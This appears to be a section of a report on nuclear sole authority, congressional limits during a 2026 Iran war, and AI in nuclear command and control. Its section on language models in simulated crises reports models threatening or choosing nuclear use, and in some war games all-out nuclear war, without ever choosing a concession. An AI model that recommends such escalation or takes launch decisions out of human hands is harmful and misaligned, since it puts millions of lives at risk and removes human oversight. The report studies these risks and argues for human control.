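Most Americans say they dislike sole authority, but their answers depend on who is president and how pollsters ask. In a 2023 survey by the Chicago Council and the Carnegie Corporation, 61% said they were somewhat or very uncomfortable with it. El Baz's *Most Americans Are Uncomfortable with the Policy of Nuclear Sole Authority* reports that 73% of Republicans and 48% of Democrats were uncomfortable while Biden was in office, and suggests that a Republican president might reverse the pattern.

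In a YouGov poll at the end of October 2025, with Trump in office, 42% said Congress should always have to approve nuclear use, 34% would exempt retaliation, and 11% thought the president should never need approval. The strictest rule was chosen by 63% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans. Three in four respondents wanted Congress to approve first use, which is roughly what Markey and Lieu propose. But the most popular answer would also require a vote before retaliation, which no bill does and which would rule out launch under attack. Many respondents were therefore probably expressing distrust of one person's power and had not thought about a half-hour deadline.

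Answers also change when the question describes a war. Singh cites a 2017 study in which Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino described an imaginary war with Iran and asked whether people would support a nuclear strike on a city, killing 100,000 civilians, to spare American troops. A majority said they would.

The Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts surveyed 750 veterans and serving personnel in June 2025, while Israel and then the United States were bombing Iranian nuclear sites. According to UMass Amherst's *As Iran Crisis Unfolded, Military-Trained Americans' Support of President's Sole Authority*, 32% thought the president should keep unilateral authority, and support fell by ten points as the bombing went on. Of those who wanted limits, 44% wanted a second person or body to authorise a launch. Asked to imagine an order to take part in the nuclear bombing of a city, 44%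 said they would comply and 42% said they would refuse. Launch crews have been screened for their willingness to fire, so the survey is weak evidence of how they would respond.

### The Iran war

Trump went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026 without authorisation from Congress. By late March, 27% of Americans trusted him to make the right decisions about using nuclear weapons, according to AP-NORC's *Most say the United States' recent military actions against Iran have gone too far*.

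The argument about launch authority became urgent on 7 April, when Trump said that "a whole civilization will die tonight" unless Iran gave in. The Union of Concerned Scientists took this and remarks by Vice President Vance as a hint at nuclear use, and called on Congress to intervene. Trump did not mention nuclear weapons in that sentence, and he agreed a two-week ceasefire with Iran the same day. Some Republicans had already criticised the threat (Hensley and Gomez, 2026, *'That is not who we are'*).

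Reformers disagreed about the remedy. Peters (2026) had argued in a newspaper article the day before that the war showed the need for his bill, which he said would prevent an impulsive first strike without weakening the country's defence. Markey, whose own bill was still in committee, called for Trump's removal and said that a war powers resolution "will not be enough" (Office of Sen. Edward Markey, 2026). Goldsmith thought new legislation was out of the question for now and wanted Congress to press the White House on its war aims, including the most extreme possibilities. In May, Slovic and McDermott (2026) addressed military and civilian leaders as well as Congress in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape' in Iran*, arguing that Trump had many of the psychological traits that might lead a president to use nuclear weapons unwisely.

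Both houses of Congress eventually passed a resolution directing Trump to withdraw American forces from the conventional war with Iran, but he refused, according to *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One* (Finucane and Bridgeman, 2026). In September the House voted for a third time to limit his power to strike Iran, with seven Republicans in favour (CBS News, *House votes to limit Trump's power to strike Iran for 3rd time*), but the war continued.

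Those votes are the best recent evidence of how a president might treat a limit set by Congress, though they are not an exact parallel. The measure that passed both houses was a concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president for signature. Since a 1983 Supreme Court decision, many lawyers have doubted that such a resolution can bind a president. Markey and Lieu's bill and Peters's would be ordinary statutes, with a much stronger claim to bind a president, but Trump could veto them, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override him. In 2026 Congress found majorities against a war that most Americans thought had gone too far, but it never came close to passing a nuclear bill.

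The war also showed that the armed forces will go on fighting after Congress has voted to stop, at least when the government's lawyers side with the president. Congress can vote again while a conventional war continues, but a nuclear strike could be over within an hour of the order. Any limit would therefore have to be law beforehand, and officers would have to be willing to apply it against the advice of the president's lawyers.

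The Democrats won the midterm elections in November, but Anderson (2026), in *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War*, sees no direct way for that victory to end the war. Nuclear legislation faces the same obstacle, and its supporters will have to start again with new bills in January.

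## Artificial intelligence in nuclear command

A second official who had to approve a first strike would probably see the same information as the president, and software already helps to produce that information. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes the American early-warning systems as semi-automated. Computers detect and track possible launches, and people interpret the results. The Pentagon now wants to add artificial intelligence, mainly machine learning, in which software learns patterns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote.

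Officials describe this work in general terms. Admiral Richard Correll, the STRATCOM commander, said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" because they help staff analyse large streams of data (quoted in Daryl Kimball, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Arms Control Association, 2026). In August, he listed the integration of AI and autonomous systems alongside NC3 modernisation, according to Salem's *STRATCOM*.

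Scharre and Depp (2026) give a more modest account in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, writing that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Both accounts could be right if STRATCOM's staff use AI every day for analysis but very little of it has reached the launch procedure.

### Step by step

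Almost all the artificial intelligence the Pentagon has announced for nuclear warning and communications sorts sensor data, for example to identify whether an object is a missile. Engineers can check the results against past launches. They cannot check software that recommends a strike in the same way, because there is no agreed right answer to compare its recommendations with.

| Step | Published use or plan | Position in late 2026 |
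|---|---|---|
| Warning | Sorting missile tracks, combining sensor data, spotting faulty sensors | Older automation in service, machine learning in development or under study |
| Conference | General data analysis at STRATCOM | In use, but with no published role in a launch conference |
| Options | Planning and target-finding in the conventional war with Iran | No announced role in choosing a nuclear option |
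| Transmission | Defending NC3 networks against cyber attack | Work under way |
| Execution | None announced | US policy requires human action |

Agahi reports that in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the warning step, to help the Space Force reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to determine whether the object is likely to be a missile. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that adapts commercial technology, announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss.

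US Space Command, rather than STRATCOM, now runs the sensors, the Missile Warning Center and the system that combines the sensor data, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, from Correll's 2025 confirmation. STRATCOM remains responsible for the integrity of the warning system as a whole. Correll wrote that he favoured adding data from a wider range of sensors. If that happens, even more of the sorting will be done before a STRATCOM commander sees anything.

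Strike options are where AI is most likely to move from sorting information to recommending choices. Kimball reports that some advocates want automation to help commanders, "up to and including the president", choose among them. The American military has already used AI to identify potential targets in Iran. If STRATCOM's planners used AI to identify targets for the black book, the software would influence the options months before a crisis, and a president reading them would have no sign of it.

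### What governments have promised

The broadest American promise, made in the Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, is to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain and France adopted nearly the same wording that year.

Joseph Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp call China's agreement a valuable first step.

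The following month, in the defence act for fiscal 2025, Congress made it American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. The provision covers the functioning of weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle that "positive human actions" carry out a president's decision. It is a statement of policy and sets no penalty. A 2023 bill from Edward Markey, Ted Lieu and others, which did not pass, would have gone further by denying money to any system that launched nuclear weapons, or selected targets for them, without meaningful human control.

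| Commitment | Producing the warning picture | Deciding | Carrying out the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 posture review | Covered, as "informing" the decision | Covered | Covered |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Not mentioned | Covered | Not mentioned |
| Defence act for fiscal 2025 | Not mentioned | Assumes that the president decides | Covered |

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have now said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. They are the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. Israel and North Korea have not, and a 2022 North Korean law provides for an "automatic" strike.

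None of these promises is a treaty, and none includes a way to verify compliance. The posture review is also an earlier administration's policy, which a president can replace. A president who made the decision alone, relying on an assessment that software wrote and nobody checked, would comply with the Lima statement. The posture review's word "informing" could cover that case, but an officer could still meet the requirement by glancing at the assessment and passing it on.

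### People who trust the machine

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports the largest experiment on this problem in a security setting. The participants, 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries, did an aircraft-identification task with the help of advice. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most.

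The participants had no training as warning officers and nothing at stake, so the effect may differ in size at NORAD. But the pattern suggests that a short training course may not solve the problem, because it would give people only a little knowledge.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, by asking them to advise or play national leaders. No government has announced that it uses one to advise on a nuclear launch, but the experiments matter because staff who already use such models for analysis may come to rely on them in a crisis.

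Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI, tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by two international relations specialists. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, each model advised a nuclear-armed state and picked one of five answers, from no escalation to nuclear use. The team varied the country and the wording, shuffled the answers, and asked every question five times, producing about 380,000 responses across all 151 scenarios.

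The share of escalation answers that threatened or recommended nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers were threats. No model recommended nuclear use in 2% or more of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

When models were asked the same question five times, all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model gave a nuclear answer in some runs and a non-nuclear answer in others. An officer who asked only once would not see this variation. Averaged across models, 31% of answers were nuclear when the model advised North Korea, compared with about 10% when it advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, because countries have different doctrines and some do threaten early nuclear use.

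The multiple-choice format left out much of what a real adviser would suggest. The models could not ask for more information, which Kehler thought an officer should do first if a president called without warning. When the team added "none of the above" to a sample of the escalation questions, models chose it 19% of the time. The team also had no human answers for comparison.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes 21 games, lasting 329 turns in all, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then privately chose an action from a ladder that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each model played one side in 12 games and both sides in another, for a total of 14 appearances.

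| Model | Reached the level of tactical nuclear use | Reached the level of threatening strategic strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The first column may overstate how often models used the weapons, because Payne's ladder ranks a threat of strategic strikes above actual tactical use. A model that only made such a threat would still appear to have passed the lower level. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because a random accident in the simulation replaced an already severe choice with a more extreme one. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once.

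GPT-5.2 reached the level of nuclear use in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. Payne warns that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the rest of the scenario. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. But every game ended with a winner, and a model playing to win has less reason to settle than a government that has to survive the outcome.

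GPT-5.2 seems cautious in one study and reckless in the other. Part of the difference arises because a game gives a model many turns in which to cross a line, and the rest probably comes from facing an opponent who escalates. Testing a model on single questions would therefore be a poor way to certify it for use in a crisis. The developers have since released newer versions of most of these models, so the figures may no longer apply.

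There is little evidence on how human experts compare with models. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier war game between the United States and China, which had no nuclear options. Max Lamparth and colleagues found that models' responses in that game could be more aggressive than those of national security experts.

### Minutes saved and faults found

The case for AI at the warning step is that it could provide better information and more time. Agahi suggests that software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with known missiles, or notice unusual readings that point to a broken sensor. Human analysts may also struggle to get through all the data quickly enough in a crisis.

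AI would save little time in a surprise attack. In Blair's timeline, the warning teams report three minutes after satellites detect a launch, so even instant software could save at most three minutes. If all of that time went to the president, the time to decide would grow from about seven minutes to ten. Software cannot make the missiles visible to radar any sooner, so a faster first report would still rely on one kind of sensor. Kimball fears that commanders would use the speed to operate faster, leaving less room for human oversight.

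Fault detection is the stronger argument for using AI, since technical faults caused several of the known false alarms. But the faulty chip of 1980 made displays at different headquarters disagree, and an ordinary program could have caught it by comparing them. Machine learning would help most with faults that resemble earlier ones without matching them exactly. It might have done little for Petrov in 1983, because the satellite system was new and sunlight on clouds had not fooled it in that way before.

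Software cannot learn from records of real nuclear missile attacks because there are none. Engineers can train it on test flights and space launches, but such data can support only limited confidence. Suppose, hypothetically, that a program has examined 3,000 harmless launches without classifying any as an attack. Statistically, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, which would mean a false alarm roughly every three years if the sensors detected 300 launches a year. Testing the program on harmless launches also doesn't show whether it would recognise a real attack.

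Agahi points out that detecting a launch is easier than judging whether it is a threat, which takes political and military context that the software may lack. Agahi cites the strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 as an example of the danger of relying on AI-generated assessments without checking the underlying intelligence. The strike killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. It was a conventional operation, in which staff had far more time to check a target than warning officers would have to check a missile report.

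AI can help defend NC3 networks by searching for signs of an intruder, a use that Scharre and Depp mention. But an intruder could try to deceive the defensive software or corrupt the data it learned from. A program that blocks unusual traffic might also block a genuine launch order, because the order would arrive in wartime conditions unlike any the program had seen. Engineers would have to choose how readily the program blocks messages, which is a form of the always/never dilemma.

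### Automating retaliation

The nuclear strategists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argue that the United States needs its own "dead hand" because hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles could leave a president too little time to respond. The system they propose would use AI to detect an attack and direct the forces according to decisions the president had made beforehand, so an enemy could gain nothing by killing the president.

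They are right about how little time an attack from close to the American coast would leave, but this does not justify their remedy, because submarines at sea can retaliate hours later if a lawful successor can reach them. Winnefeld's delayed response and better command aircraft would help with that without handing the judgement to software. Even Perimeter, as Yarynich described it, left the last step to duty officers.

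An automated system would also remove the human check that caught the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. It would have to be public to deter anyone, which would give an enemy a reason to look for ways to disable it. If Russia built one as well, an error in either country's system could set off the other's.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, worry about a different use of automation, which is to make nuclear threats more believable. A threat against another nuclear power is normally hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal, but a government might be more convincing if it had visibly given up the choice of whether to launch. They tested this with British members of Parliament and members of the public, who read that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack on NATO countries that came to Estonia's aid. Respondents found the threat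 more credible when Russia had automated it, and were more willing to back down.

The result shows how believable a threat seems on paper. A real government would also ask whether the automation was genuine, since it could not inspect the software and Moscow would have strong reason to keep a hidden off switch. But Schwartz and Horowitz's argument requires only that leaders might be tempted to automate, and the result supports that. The result also weakens the case for an American dead hand, because automation that makes threats of retaliation more believable would do the same for threats of aggression.

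### What human control would require in practice

Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for security agreements that turn the "broad political principle" of human control into operational safeguards. How well a human in the loop guards against false alarms depends largely on what that person can see. Suppose software wrongly reports an attack once in 1,000 days. Officers with separate access to the satellite and radar data might accept 5% of those false reports, or about one every 55 years. Officers who saw only the software's summary might accept 80%, or about one every three and a half years.

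The figures are invented, but they suggest some rules. Warning officers would need to see the original readings beside the software's conclusion. Satellite and radar reports would have to stay separate until a person had compared them, because a program that merged them could weaken the main technical safeguard against a false alarm. Crews would also need to practise with the software switched off, and with deliberate errors in it, so that commanders could measure how often people accept a wrong answer.

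In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams proposes that every nuclear-armed state carry out regular independent reviews of its nuclear systems, including their use of AI. Earlier reviews could assume that equipment behaves largely as designed and that engineers can test it adequately, but Williams thinks neither assumption may hold for AI. Reviewers would first need a list of every use of AI in or connected to the nuclear system, including intelligence and planning software that is not classed as NC3. Jensen and colleagues say evaluators should test the exact system in use, with its own instructions and documents, because it may behave differently from the underlying model.

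An agreement between states on artificial intelligence in nuclear command would be harder to verify than one on missiles, because states can count silos by satellite but cannot see what software a command post runs. Governments could still tell each other which tasks they reserve for people, and agree on what words such as "decision" cover.

Nuclear safeguards may also be a model for other military uses of AI. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, warns that replacing the people in a command network with AI could let one hack, one coup plotter or one faulty system misdirect much of a force. Torges recommends borrowing the authentication of orders, limits on how much of the force any one post can reach, and checks on the orders themselves, such as a second approval or refusal by subordinates. Commanders have good reason to adopt the first two, which protect their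 control. They often resist checks on their orders, which usually can't be adopted without their agreement.
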